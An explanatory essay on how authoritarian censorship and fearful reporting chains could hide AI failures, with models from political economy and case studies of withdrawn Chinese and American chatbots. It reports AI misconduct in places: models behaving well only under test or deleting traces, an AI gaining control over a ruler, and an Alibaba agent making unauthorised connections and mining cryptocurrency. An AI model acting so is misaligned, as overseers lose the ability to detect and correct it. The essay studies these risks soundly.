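# Suppression of bad news about AI failures in authoritarian information systems

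## The dictator's information problem and why it matters for AI safety

The dictator's information problem is that an authoritarian ruler who punishes dissent and bad news receives less truthful information about the country. Subjects applaud regardless of what they privately think, officials leave out facts that might get them dismissed, and the press prints only what the censor permits. Political scientists and economists have studied the problem mainly to explain why dictators misjudge their own popularity or get into ruinous wars. It matters for AI safety because people can correct a faulty AI system only after somebody has found the fault and told someone with the power to act.

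AI safety researchers worry most about failures involving misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The worst outcome they discuss is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Smaller incidents would probably come first, such as a model working around a restriction or behaving well only during tests. Whether such incidents would serve as warnings under authoritarian rule is mostly a question about China, the authoritarian state that builds frontier AI.

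A failure can stay hidden from the ruler, the domestic public or foreign researchers, and one group may know about it when another does not. A ministry that learns of an incident through a closed channel (a route by which failures reach the authorities but not the public) can order a repair while users and foreigners know nothing. A laboratory can also describe its own model's misconduct in an English-language paper that foreign specialists read but no minister sees. A ruler who does not know about a failure will not order a stop to it. If the public does not know, people go on trusting the product and nobody presses for a remedy, and if foreign researchers do not know, other developers may repeat the mistake. Public disclosure, the publication of a failure in a form that outsiders can read and examine, has the best chance of reaching all three groups.

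### Why subjects and advisers keep quiet

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Wintrobe (1998) wrote that a ruler cannot use force or money to find out whether his people genuinely worship him. His example was Nero. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending the emperor every prize for lyre playing, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argued more generally that subjects under threat avoid anything that might displease the ruler, so the more power he has over them, the less he knows about what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

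Another economist, Timur Kuran, had already worked out the subjects' side of this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), which used the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. Each person in his model weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of betraying a conviction. Let x be someone's private position, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of society that this person expects to back the opposition. Siding with the government then yields f(1 − S) + N(1 − x), and siding with the opposition yields F(S) + N(x). Here f and F are reputational gains, N is the value of integrity, and each rises with the quantity in its brackets. The model leaves out the effect of a person's choice on who governs, because one person's influence is negligible.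 While S looks small, even people who detest the government may praise it. A slight rise in S leads the most discontented to switch sides, which raises S further, and a regime that looked unshakeable can collapse.

Kuran's evidence is that such collapses surprised many well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where at least one government had its own confidential polling. Every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". The revolution still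 surprised the leadership, even though pollsters had a confidential channel for their findings.

An engineer deciding whether to report a misbehaving AI system faces much the same calculation. One report probably won't change the company's plans, and it may well end the engineer's career. But unlike a private opinion, which can stay in someone's head, an AI failure usually leaves a log and has at least one witness. Wintrobe and Kuran therefore give good reason to expect that people will not report known failures to their superiors, especially those that embarrass a powerful sponsor, but less reason to expect that nobody will know about the failures.

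*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines when the dilemma is a serious problem for a ruler. In its model, a popular ruler always sees public support, and an unpopular one sees it anyway with probability q, which rises with repression. A ruler whose initial chance of being popular was p should, on seeing support, revise it to p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 0.3, seeing support raises the estimate to 81% when q is 0.1, but only to 35% when q is 0.8, so the ruler under heavy repression learns almost nothing. He can then mobilise his security forces against a threat that may not exist, or hold back and risk missing a real one. The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu held back, and in late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting cheers from a crowd that party officials had assembled. He heard jeers instead, and was dead within four days.

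A ruler who reads reassuring reports about AI systems can make the same two mistakes. He can leave a dangerous system running or pay for unnecessary shutdowns and inspections. Bad information therefore does not always lead to inaction. Gehlbach and colleagues find that highly repressive rulers mobilise every time because repression makes mobilising easier, and a ruler with firm control over his technology companies might likewise order precautions for every system. Partly competitive elections, their main remedy, ease the dilemma because a convincing win discourages the opposition from mounting a challenge, but an election result has no effect on a malfunctioning AI system.

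Fear at the bottom is only part of the trouble if the ruler also chooses poor advisers at the top. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, built a model in which this choice is rational. A ruler appoints an adviser who detects, with accuracy θ, whether the regime is vulnerable. An adviser who sees danger can report it, or can falsely reassure the ruler and hope for a reward R from the rival who takes over. He lies when R exceeds the threshold

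R* = w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π),

where w is the wage for loyalty, π the punishment for betrayal and q the prior chance that the regime is vulnerable. Suppose that q is 0.2, w is 1 and π is 4. An adviser who is right 60% of the time then needs a reward above 14.3 before he will betray the ruler. One who is right 90% of the time will do it for anything above 3.2, because he can be confident that the ruler really will fall. Competence makes advisers dangerous.

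Repression worsens the trade-off between loyalty and skill over time. A ruler who has executed opponents can expect execution after losing power, so loyalty comes to matter more than skill, and the ruler ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble". In their historical examples, from Nicholas II in 1914 to Putin in 2022, the inner circle failed to warn the ruler but did not commit treason. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that rulers are less likely to hear about failures that take expertise to recognise. Any loyal official can see that a chatbot has insulted the leader, but one without technical judgement may not realise that a system behaves differently when it detects a test, and may sincerely pass on the good test result. It is less clear that the theory applies to laboratories and testing institutes. A ruler fears a clever adviser because a rival could reward the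 adviser for lying, and few rivals have much to offer a software tester. Egorov and Sonin note one exception to their pattern, Francisco Franco, who brought in competent technocrats late in his rule over Spain, after repression had fallen sharply.

### Why some rulers let bad news through

A second body of theory starts from rulers' awareness of the problem. In *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin considered a ruler who needs to know whether his bureaucrats are doing their jobs. He can ask a secret service, which may collude with the bureaucrats it watches, or tolerate fairly free media, which are harder to corrupt but may help citizens coordinate against him. A dictator who lives off oil has less need of an effective bureaucracy, and so less reason to tolerate free media, than one who is poor in resources. On this view, an oil-rich autocracy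 that buys its AI abroad would hide more failures than one that depends on a productive technology industry. Collusion could also affect AI oversight, since a state testing body can grow close to the companies it tests.

Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) models a regime that adjusts censorship more finely. It permits investigative reporting on lower-level officials, which improves government, but tightens or loosens the limit according to how tense society is, so that readers never discover how widespread discontent has become. In calm times, the press could then report failures it can blame on a hospital, a city government or a small company, but not failures of a national programme. In an extension of the model, the regime may allow the press to report less when more information escapes its control, as it does through the internet. One practical weakness of such a system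 is that provincial propaganda offices have their own motive to suppress local bad news, even when the central government wants to know about it.

The largest body of evidence on what Chinese censors remove comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They built a system that downloaded social media posts before censors reached them and later checked which had been removed. It gathered about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, on 85 topics ranging from the artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors targeted posts about events that could bring crowds together, and during those events they removed praise of the government as well as attacks on it. Posts that criticized the state were no more likely to be removed than other posts.

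According to Lantern, a project that builds tools for getting round censorship, the share of censored posts in the paper rose by an average of 27 percentage points when a collective action event set off a surge in discussion, but did not rise during surges over government policy or ordinary news. So censorship of an AI failure would depend less on its technical seriousness than on whether it could bring people together. Censors would remove posts about a fatal robotaxi crash that brought grieving relatives onto the street. They would leave up most complaints about a chatbot's false answers, and would find little to remove about a misaligned model that had not yet harmed anyone.

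This evidence is limited because the posts date from 2011 and came from ordinary users, who rarely see inside a laboratory. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, also objects that King and colleagues, like Lorentzen, treat all criticism alike, when different kinds affect different sources of a regime's legitimacy and worry censors to different degrees. If leadership in AI becomes one of those sources, news of a failure could become sensitive even without collective action. The censorship system also creates a conflict of interest. The Chinese government leaves much of the censoring to internet companies and may fine or close those that fall short. Baidu, whose blog service was among the largest sources in the sample, now develops language models too, so it has both the means and a motive to remove complaints about its own products.

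The two bodies of theory differ mostly on who stays uninformed. The work of Wintrobe, Kuran, and Egorov and Sonin suggests that the ruler does. In Lorentzen's model, the regime knows more than its people because it decides how much they may read. None of these writers had foreign researchers in mind, and a government could hide an AI failure from foreign researchers for reasons of commerce or military secrecy that have little to do with repression at home.

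### From a failure to its correction

Correcting an AI failure takes at least four steps. Someone has to notice the failure and report it, superiors have to pass the report on, and someone with authority has to decide to act. Repression can weaken each step in a different way.

People are more likely to notice AI failures when many of them are looking and can compare what they see. Independent auditors and academics test for things that a company would rather not test for. Journalists let a user discover that thousands of others have had the same odd experience. Without these groups, the developer's staff and the state's testers are nearly the only observers, and what they see depends heavily on their competence.

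Fear matters at the second step. Legal protection for whistleblowers, where it exists and courts enforce it, reduces the personal risk of speaking, a risk that people weigh in Kuran's model. Engineers in democracies also sign confidentiality agreements and worry about their jobs, so the difference is one of degree. But a dismissed engineer in an open society can usually go to a newspaper, which isn't an option where newspapers answer to a propaganda office.

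Upward reporting, in which lower officials or companies pass information to their superiors, can fail because each superior who receives a report is partly answerable for what it describes. He can withhold bad news without lying, by dropping a paragraph or waiting until after the next inspection. Chinese officials who relay citizens' complaints tend to omit those that implicate their own associates. A free press helps here mainly because a minister can read it without asking the people below him.

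A ruler may still make the wrong decision after the news reaches him. If he has staked his prestige on AI, he may not want to believe it, and no opposition party or court can force him to act. Autocracy also has an advantage at this last step, because a ruler who is convinced can order a system shut down within the day, while a democratic government might first have to argue over its legal powers.

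### A worked example

Even when no one in a hierarchy is especially timid, ordinary caution at each level can keep most bad news from the ruler. Suppose an engineer notices a failure and the news must go through four levels, each of which passes bad news on with probability 0.7. The news reaches the ruler with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the ruler never learns of about three in four such failures.

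If the ruler also has a second, independent channel, perhaps a newspaper, that works 30% of the time, both channels fail with probability 0.76 × 0.7 = 0.53. The news then arrives with probability 0.47, nearly double the 0.24 from the original chain alone. Removing one level from that chain would have raised the probability only to 0.34.

How much silence should reassure a ruler depends on how likely news of a failure is to reach him. Suppose the prior probability of a failure is 10%, the probability that news of a real failure arrives is d, and there are no false alarms. If no news comes, the probability that a failure has happened anyway is 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]. When d is 0.24, this is 7.8%, hardly less than the original 10%. When d is 0.9, it is 1.1%. A ruler who hears nothing and believes his system reports 90% of failures, when it actually reports 24%, therefore underestimates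 the danger about sevenfold.

This calculation depends heavily on the channels being independent. Suppose instead that both end at the same minister, who decides what the ruler sees and passes news on with probability 0.7. The first channel, with three levels at 0.7, brings the news to his desk with probability 0.34. Let the second bring it there with probability 0.43, so that it still reaches the ruler 30% of the time. Adding channels under this minister gives some protection against a careless clerk but very little against the minister himself, because the ruler's chance of hearing can never exceed 0.7. The minister's candour will also vary with the news. If he could lose his post over the failure and passes the news on with probability 0.2, the two channels together deliver it with probability 0.12. If the second channel were a newspaper outside his control, the figure would be 0.35.

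These probabilities assume that somebody has noticed the failure. An AI system that hides its conduct, for instance by behaving well under test or deleting traces of what it did, lowers all of them, because someone must notice a failure before any channel can report it. If people notice only half of such failures, the two independent channels deliver the news with probability 0.23 instead of 0.47, which cancels the benefit of the second channel. In an open society, too, a reporting system that works nine times in ten would fall to 0.45, and the chance that a failure has occurred when none is reported would rise from 1.1% to 5.8%.

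The probabilities are assumptions, and real ones would differ from case to case. If the same fault causes five separate incidents, and each independently has a 0.24 chance of reaching the ruler, the chance that at least one does is about 0.75. Repetition therefore makes the ruler more likely to learn of everyday faults, but it helps less when one official suppresses all five reports for the same reason, or when the first serious incident is already a loss of control.

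### When the ruler's informant is an AI system

A ruler tired of flatterers might hope to replace them with AI, which has no job to lose or patron to protect. Molly Roberts, one of the three researchers who counted the censored posts, said in an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex (*Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*) that AI might let a government sort through the information it collects without relying on human agents who have their own incentives.

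The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks this is how an AI system could come to control a dictator. He considers such a takeover far more likely than a science-fiction robot rebellion, and far easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. The system would need to influence only one person or a small circle, rather than a legislature, courts and a press that compete with one another. According to Harari, the only thing missing is enough trust in the system among the people at the top.

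In the terms of the worked example, such a ruler has merged all his channels into one and relies on a system that might fail to report its own failures. But Harari's argument is a conjecture about incentives, and theories of dictatorship partly support it and partly undercut it. A ruler who has learned to distrust clever advisers, as Egorov and Sonin describe, might distrust a clever machine for the same reason. He would also have reason to doubt it because censorship and self-censorship leave less data for such a system to learn from. Yet he would be more tempted to trust the machine the more his officials had failed him.

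## Chatbots withdrawn after public failures in China and elsewhere, 2016 to 2026

Consumer chatbot failures are among the hardest AI failures for an authoritarian state to hide, because the person who notices is usually a customer, who can post a screenshot without asking a superior. The news doesn't depend on officials passing it upward. Five Chinese episodes between 2017 and 2026 came to light in roughly this way. Four American episodes from 2016 to 2025 provide a comparison.

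### The Chinese cases

In March 2017 the internet company Tencent added two chatbots, BabyQ and XiaoBing, to QQ, its messaging service with more than 800 million monthly users. Tencent developed BabyQ with the Beijing firm Turing Robot, and Microsoft developed XiaoBing. Users were soon sharing screenshots of awkward answers, some of which appear in ABC News' *Rogue chatbots taken offline in China* (2017). When asked whether it loved the Communist Party, BabyQ replied "No". It replied to the slogan "Long live the Communist Party" by asking whether such a corrupt regime could live forever. XiaoBing replied that its "China dream", a phrase from one of Xi Jinping's campaigns, was to go to America.

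Tencent pulled both bots. Chinese media first reported the news on 30 July, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. In its statement, Tencent said only that independent third parties provided the services and that it was adjusting them, although Tencent had helped to build BabyQ. Liu writes in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it is unclear whether the company censored itself or obeyed a government order. Turing Robot said it was not aware of the removal. When reporters then tried BabyQ on Turing Robot's website, it answered repeated questions about the Party with "How about we change the topic", the Taipei Times reported, and it also deflected questions about Taiwan.

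Neither company published a technical cause. ABC News thought the bots might have picked up their opinions from users. Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* reported unconfirmed online claims that the internet police had called BabyQ's programmers in to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning. Radio Free Asia also attributed the line about the American dream to BabyQ, while other outlets attributed it to XiaoBing. Reporters could not verify some of the screenshots, so it is a little uncertain which bot produced which line.

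The Hangzhou firm YuanYu launched ChatYuan on 3 February 2023 as China's first challenger to ChatGPT and suspended it six days later for "suspected violation of laws and regulations", as quoted in TheLowDown's *The strange demise of China ChatGPT's competitor*. A later notice cited system maintenance and promised a quick return. According to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023), a screenshot of the bot's gloomy analysis of the Chinese economy went viral, and many users joked that an AI that did not lie had failed the political test. Taiwan News reproduced another answer, in which the bot called Russia's actions in Ukraine a war of aggression.

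YuanYu had evidently tried to censor its product. One tester who asked for a comment on Xi Jinping got a message that the question contained forbidden terms. A list of forbidden terms can block a question about the leader, but it does little to stop a pessimistic answer to an ordinary question about investment. Users guessed that the screenshots led to the suspension, which is plausible, but neither notice identified an offending answer.

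In October 2023 a parent complained to iFlytek, a company best known for voice recognition, about a text on a child's study tablet. The text called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution, according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Reuters could not verify the account. Photographs of the complaint spread online, and iFlytek permanently removed the text. The chairman, Liu Qingfeng, told Chinese media that a supplier had provided the content for a trial and that the company had punished both the supplier and its own staff, but he gave no technical cause.

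On Tuesday 24 October, iFlytek's shares fell by 9.97%, wiping out more than 10 billion yuan of market value. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0”* (2023) calls the complaint the most probable reason, and the technology news site TechNode also reported a suspected link. Weak earnings could also explain the fall, since third-quarter profit had dropped by 82%. But *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (Tongzhou Old Cat, 2023) reports that iFlytek published those results on the evening of Thursday 19 October, which gave investors two trading days to sell on the earnings before the shares fell.

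It is doubtful that AI wrote the essay, although China Media Project's *China’s AI Hallucination Challenge* (2024) attributes it to Spark, iFlytek's language model, and VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024) describes it as machine-generated. Liu's account suggests that it was stored material from outside the company. Tongzhou Old Cat adds that the essay had a title, "Lin Xiangru" (an ancient Chinese statesman), and that customer service at first told the parent it had passed review. These details sound more like stored content than an answer generated on the spot. Liu's remedy was to apply the content checks built for iFlytek's language model to the tablet, so AI's only role may have been to screen content afterwards.

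The same doubt applies to a children's smartwatch from Qihoo 360, a large Chinese technology company. In August 2024, a parent in Henan province asked it whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world and posted the result. The answer mentioned small eyes and big faces, called the stupid ones among Chinese people the stupidest in the world, and credited Westerners with all high-tech inventions. Zhou Hongyi, the company's founder, said the same day that the watch ran on technology from May 2022, which copied from public websites and was not AI in the strict sense. He said 360 had removed the harmful material and was upgrading the watch to an AI version. Shares in 360 fell 3.69% the next day, according to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”*.

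China Media Project was sceptical of Zhou, because 360 had advertised the watch as having "AI voice support" and had a history of denials about its watch software. But the answer itself gives him some support. VOA quotes it as opening with "The following is from 360 search", and a voice assistant can read out a web page without composing anything. *Chinese Children's AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, covers devices from 360, Xiaomi and Little Genius. Their output included slander of Mao and denial of the Nanjing Massacre, and the manufacturers blamed third-party data or unofficial firmware.

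Tencent's assistant Yuanbao caused offence with replies that had no political content. On 2 January 2026, someone using the name Jianghan posted screenshots on the social network RedNote of a session in which Yuanbao was supposed to fix some code. Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026) describes replies that dismissed the request and ended with "get lost". Tencent replied under the post that it had checked the logs and found that the user had done nothing to provoke the replies and that no employee had typed them. It attributed them to a rare anomaly in the model's output and promised an internal investigation. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reported all this on a Shenzhen news site, along with an analyst's speculation that the model had learned the abuse from programmers' notes in its training data.

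Despite the investigation, the problem recurred about six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve. A man in Xi'an was using Yuanbao to make a greeting image, and after about five rounds of changes the image carried an obscenity about his mother in place of good wishes for his career, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). Tencent apologised again, blamed abnormal output in multi-turn conversations and said it had corrected the fault. Nobody reported that it had withdrawn the service or punished anyone. In May a smaller company also apologised and made urgent fixes after its accounting app compared clothes that a user had bought for their father to funeral attire, according to OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026).

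### The American cases

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversation, on Twitter in March 2016. Users quickly got it to claim that Jews had carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks and that Hitler was right, partly by using a function that made it repeat whatever they dictated. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets and took Tay offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025). Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked. PCWorld noted that he did not say how the attack worked.

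On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that "Sydney", Microsoft's name for an early version of its Bing chatbot, had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Hardly anyone noticed the complaint. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company spent months adjusting its models to fix such replies. Microsoft still released the new Bing to a wider group in February 2023, and journalists encountered the same behaviour. In its post *The new Bing & Edge*, the company explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke a tone the company had not designed. It then capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day.

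Google paused Gemini's images of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature, when users circulated historically inaccurate pictures, including some of Black Nazi soldiers. The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without excluding requests for which a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

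In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his platform X, published antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update late on 7 July had restored obsolete instructions and stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said its staff then ran experiments to find which instructions had caused the posts, and it published those instructions. One was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which xAI said led it to echo extremists.

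| Case | What it produced | Who exposed it | Company's action | Reported punishment | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyQ and XiaoBing, 2017 | Rejection of the Party; a dream of America | Users, with screenshots | Removed both about four months after launch | Unconfirmed rumour of police questioning | None; pointed to third parties |
| ChatYuan, 2023 | Gloom about the economy; criticism of Russia's war | Users, with screenshots | Suspended it six days after launch | None | None; cited legal violations, then maintenance |
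| iFlytek tablet, 2023 | Text critical of Mao | A parent | Removed the text within days | Company punished supplier and staff | Supplier's text |
| 360 watch, 2024 | Insults to Chinese people | A parent | Announced removal of the answer the same day | None | Old system copying from websites |
| Yuanbao, January 2026 | Insults during coding | A user, with screenshots | Apologised and promised an investigation | None | "Rare" output anomaly |
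| Yuanbao, February 2026 | Obscenity in a greeting image | A user | Apologised and announced a fix | None | Abnormal output in multi-turn chats |
| Tay, 2016 | Antisemitic and pro-Hitler tweets | Twitter users | Took it offline within 16 hours | None | Coordinated attack; no mechanism given |
| Bing's Sydney, 2023 | Hostile replies | A tester, then journalists | Capped chat length about three months after the first complaint | None | Long sessions confuse the model |
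| Gemini images, 2024 | Historically false pictures | Users | Paused images of people after three weeks | None | Two faults in tuning |
| Grok, 2025 | Antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts | X users | Disabled it after 16 hours | Turkish court blocked some posts; EU summoned xAI | Exact instructions published |

### What screenshots reveal

Ordinary users exposed chatbot failures under both political systems, and Chinese newspapers also covered the subject. The Beijing News reported on the 360 watch and quoted experts who said that no developer could eliminate such errors, although none of the experts would give their names. The Chinese public could therefore learn a good deal about these failures.

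Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group based in the United States, published the first English-language report about the watch on 27 August, five or six days after the parent's post on Chinese social media. The delay hardly mattered in this case, but foreign researchers might have missed the incident if Colville had not seen the post.

The Sydney case shows that a public complaint can achieve little. The forum post was public for almost three months before the wider release, and Microsoft was already working on the problem, yet few people outside the company seem to have paid attention until journalists had the same experience. Someone had noticed the failure and reported it, but Microsoft still made a poor decision about when to launch, for reasons unrelated to censorship.

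Screenshots also show what a product did but not why. Grok is a partial exception because xAI lets people read its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's question. In February 2025, X users found an instruction there to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed a recently hired employee, according to Fortune (2025). None of the Chinese companies in these cases gave customers anything similar to inspect, so their customers could see the failures but not what caused them.

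The symptoms also have to look wrong to a layperson. A user who receives a competent, polite answer sees no fault to photograph, even if the model behaves differently under test.

### Political offence and punishment

Chinese companies reacted more severely to political offence than to rudeness. They took BabyQ, XiaoBing and ChatYuan out of service after they gave political answers, and iFlytek punished people over a text about Mao. Tencent apologised after Yuanbao twice swore at customers. This pattern is consistent with the idea that penalties in China depend more on political embarrassment than on danger.

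However, the evidence is thin. iFlytek is the only company that confirmed a punishment, and it imposed that punishment itself. The wording of ChatYuan's notice suggests that a regulator intervened, but nobody has shown that one did. The cases also differ in more than political content. YuanYu was a newcomer, while Tencent is one of the largest companies in China. Tencent's size may have given it more latitude in 2026, though it did not prevent BabyQ's withdrawal in 2017.

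None of the Chinese failures was dangerous, so they cannot show what happens to a company whose product is dangerous but politically harmless. They support the narrower conclusion that a political offence can be enough to get a harmless product withdrawn. Regulators had also begun to address non-political harms. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, published draft rules for human-like chatbots. According to Li, the rules would require companies to prevent output that insults people and to intervene when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm.

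Elsewhere, too, punishment did not closely match danger. Swindle (2025) reports in *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* that Poland asked the European Commission to investigate Grok's antisemitic posts, and that the Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting. The European Union later fined X 120 million euros, the first penalty under the bloc's rules for online content. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that regulators objected to the platform's blue checkmarks, which they called a deceptive design. Far worse output followed in late 2025 and early 2026, when Grok generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children. In December 2026, Vergnolle (2026) was still asking in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe would enforce its existing law.

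If Chinese engineers learn from the iFlytek case, they will check for politically unacceptable output before anything else. Companies have limited staff for testing, and someone can lose their job over a sentence about Mao, whereas an insult requires only an apology. Management would then hear mostly about political failures, even in a company where nobody is afraid to report other kinds. Later efforts to train models to avoid political subjects are consistent with this incentive, but five cases are too few to show that other testing suffered.

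### How much the companies explained

American companies generally explained more than Chinese companies did. Google described two mistakes in its tuning, and xAI published the instructions at fault, so other developers could test them in different models. The Chinese companies released nothing that would let outsiders run such a test.

The gap is narrower than this pair of examples suggests. Microsoft's explanation of Sydney, that long sessions confuse the model, is not much more informative than Tencent's remark about multi-turn conversations, although Microsoft did say roughly how long was too long and set a limit that users could see. Microsoft withheld the mechanism behind Tay's failure. Zhou's account of the 360 watch was quite specific. Zhou identified the method, copying from websites, and the date of the technology, and readers could check part of the account against the wording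 of the watch's answer.

Companies in both countries also tended to blame causes outside their own management. Tencent blamed third parties, Liu Qingfeng a supplier, and Microsoft Tay's attackers. After Grok brought "white genocide" into unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed an unnamed employee for an unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Even the detailed account in July came only after Musk had said, more vaguely, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which placed more of the blame on users.

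Fuller explanations are also rare in open societies. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Since early 2023 the database's editors have marked any public response from the developer or deployer, and only 5.8% of new incidents have one. Even when one large technology company had both built and deployed the system, so that it was clear whom to ask, many incidents drew few or no formal responses. Google and xAI explained their failures after international scandals, which most failures do not cause.

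### Did anyone delete the evidence?

No account of these five Chinese episodes documents a censor removing posts or news reports about them. The one recorded deletion is of Jianghan's original RedNote post about Yuanbao, which Business Insider found had disappeared by the following Tuesday. It is unclear whether the user, the platform or somebody else removed it, and other copies of the screenshots were still circulating on RedNote.

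A second hint of suppression is that posts about the 360 watch drew barely four million views. Users on the social network Weibo were surprised that it did not become a hot topic, as perceived insults to China usually do. Weibo could have limited the topic's reach, or people may have cared less about a watch. Bloomberg's *China’s AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot Ban* (2023) contains the clearest report of deleted news, but the articles it mentions as having vanished were about an official order to cut off access to ChatGPT, not a malfunction.

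The lack of documented deletions fits the pattern that King and colleagues found. To establish that pattern for chatbots, researchers would likewise have to save posts before censors reached them, because quick deletion would otherwise leave much the same record as no deletion.

Some evidence of failures outside China has also disappeared. Microsoft deleted Tay's worst tweets while the bot was still running. The forum where the Indian user reported Sydney is offline, though an archived copy survives, according to a note Willison added in July 2025 to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023). On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked for insulting the president, the founder of the republic and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). This is the clearest example here of a state hiding a chatbot's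 output from its own public, though foreigners could still read about it.

### The failures that nobody recorded

Every case described above became news, so the list omits any failure that a company or government successfully hid. It therefore cannot show how often hiding works, or whether Chinese companies concealed other failures and how many.

Incident databases have the same difficulty on a larger scale, and they also have a language bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents affecting children, drew on three public repositories, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and notes that all three rely predominantly on English-language reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, found that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking developers. The chatbot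 entries fit this pattern. The AI Incident Database holds 28 reports on Tay and 16 on the QQ bots, but only one on Yuanbao's insults in January 2026, an article from the American outlet Business Insider.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a service that collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and uses language models to identify AI incidents in them. The monitor has entries for both Yuanbao episodes, and its entry on a promotional text from the games company NetEase lists an article in Chinese. It therefore includes some Chinese failures, but only if a news outlet has published them. The OECD says the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents worldwide.

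Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three quantities that a raw count mixes together. Let E be the amount of use that exposes people to harm, h the harm per unit of use, and r the share of harmful events that somebody reports. The recorded number is then

R = E × h × r.

If two countries each have 1,000 harmful AI failures a year, and 10% become public in one and 2% in the other, a database will hold 100 incidents from the first country and 20 from the second. A careless reader will conclude that the second country's AI is five times safer.

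Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends within one source, because a steady reporting bias cancels out. If the share of failures reported stays the same, the ratio of this year's count to last year's depends only on the amount of use and the harm per use. The comparison is less useful in a country where the authorities adjust that share, as the regime does in Lorentzen's model. If harm per use doubles in a year when the censor halves the share of failures reported, and use is constant, the count stays the same.

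In open societies r can jump too, sometimes because of a single company. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries represented two such conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, including an entry based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Part of that increase must come from disclosure, because nobody outside OpenAI could have counted those conversations. Failures during a model's training or internal testing are even harder for outsiders to count, because no customer is there to record them.

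## The ROME agent: an Alibaba team reports its own model's misconduct

Outsiders usually learn that a model misbehaved during training only if its developers write about it. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba did so in a long technical paper posted on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. They reported that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running code and using other software, had made unauthorised connections from the company's cloud. It had also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, and none of its tasks called for either activity.

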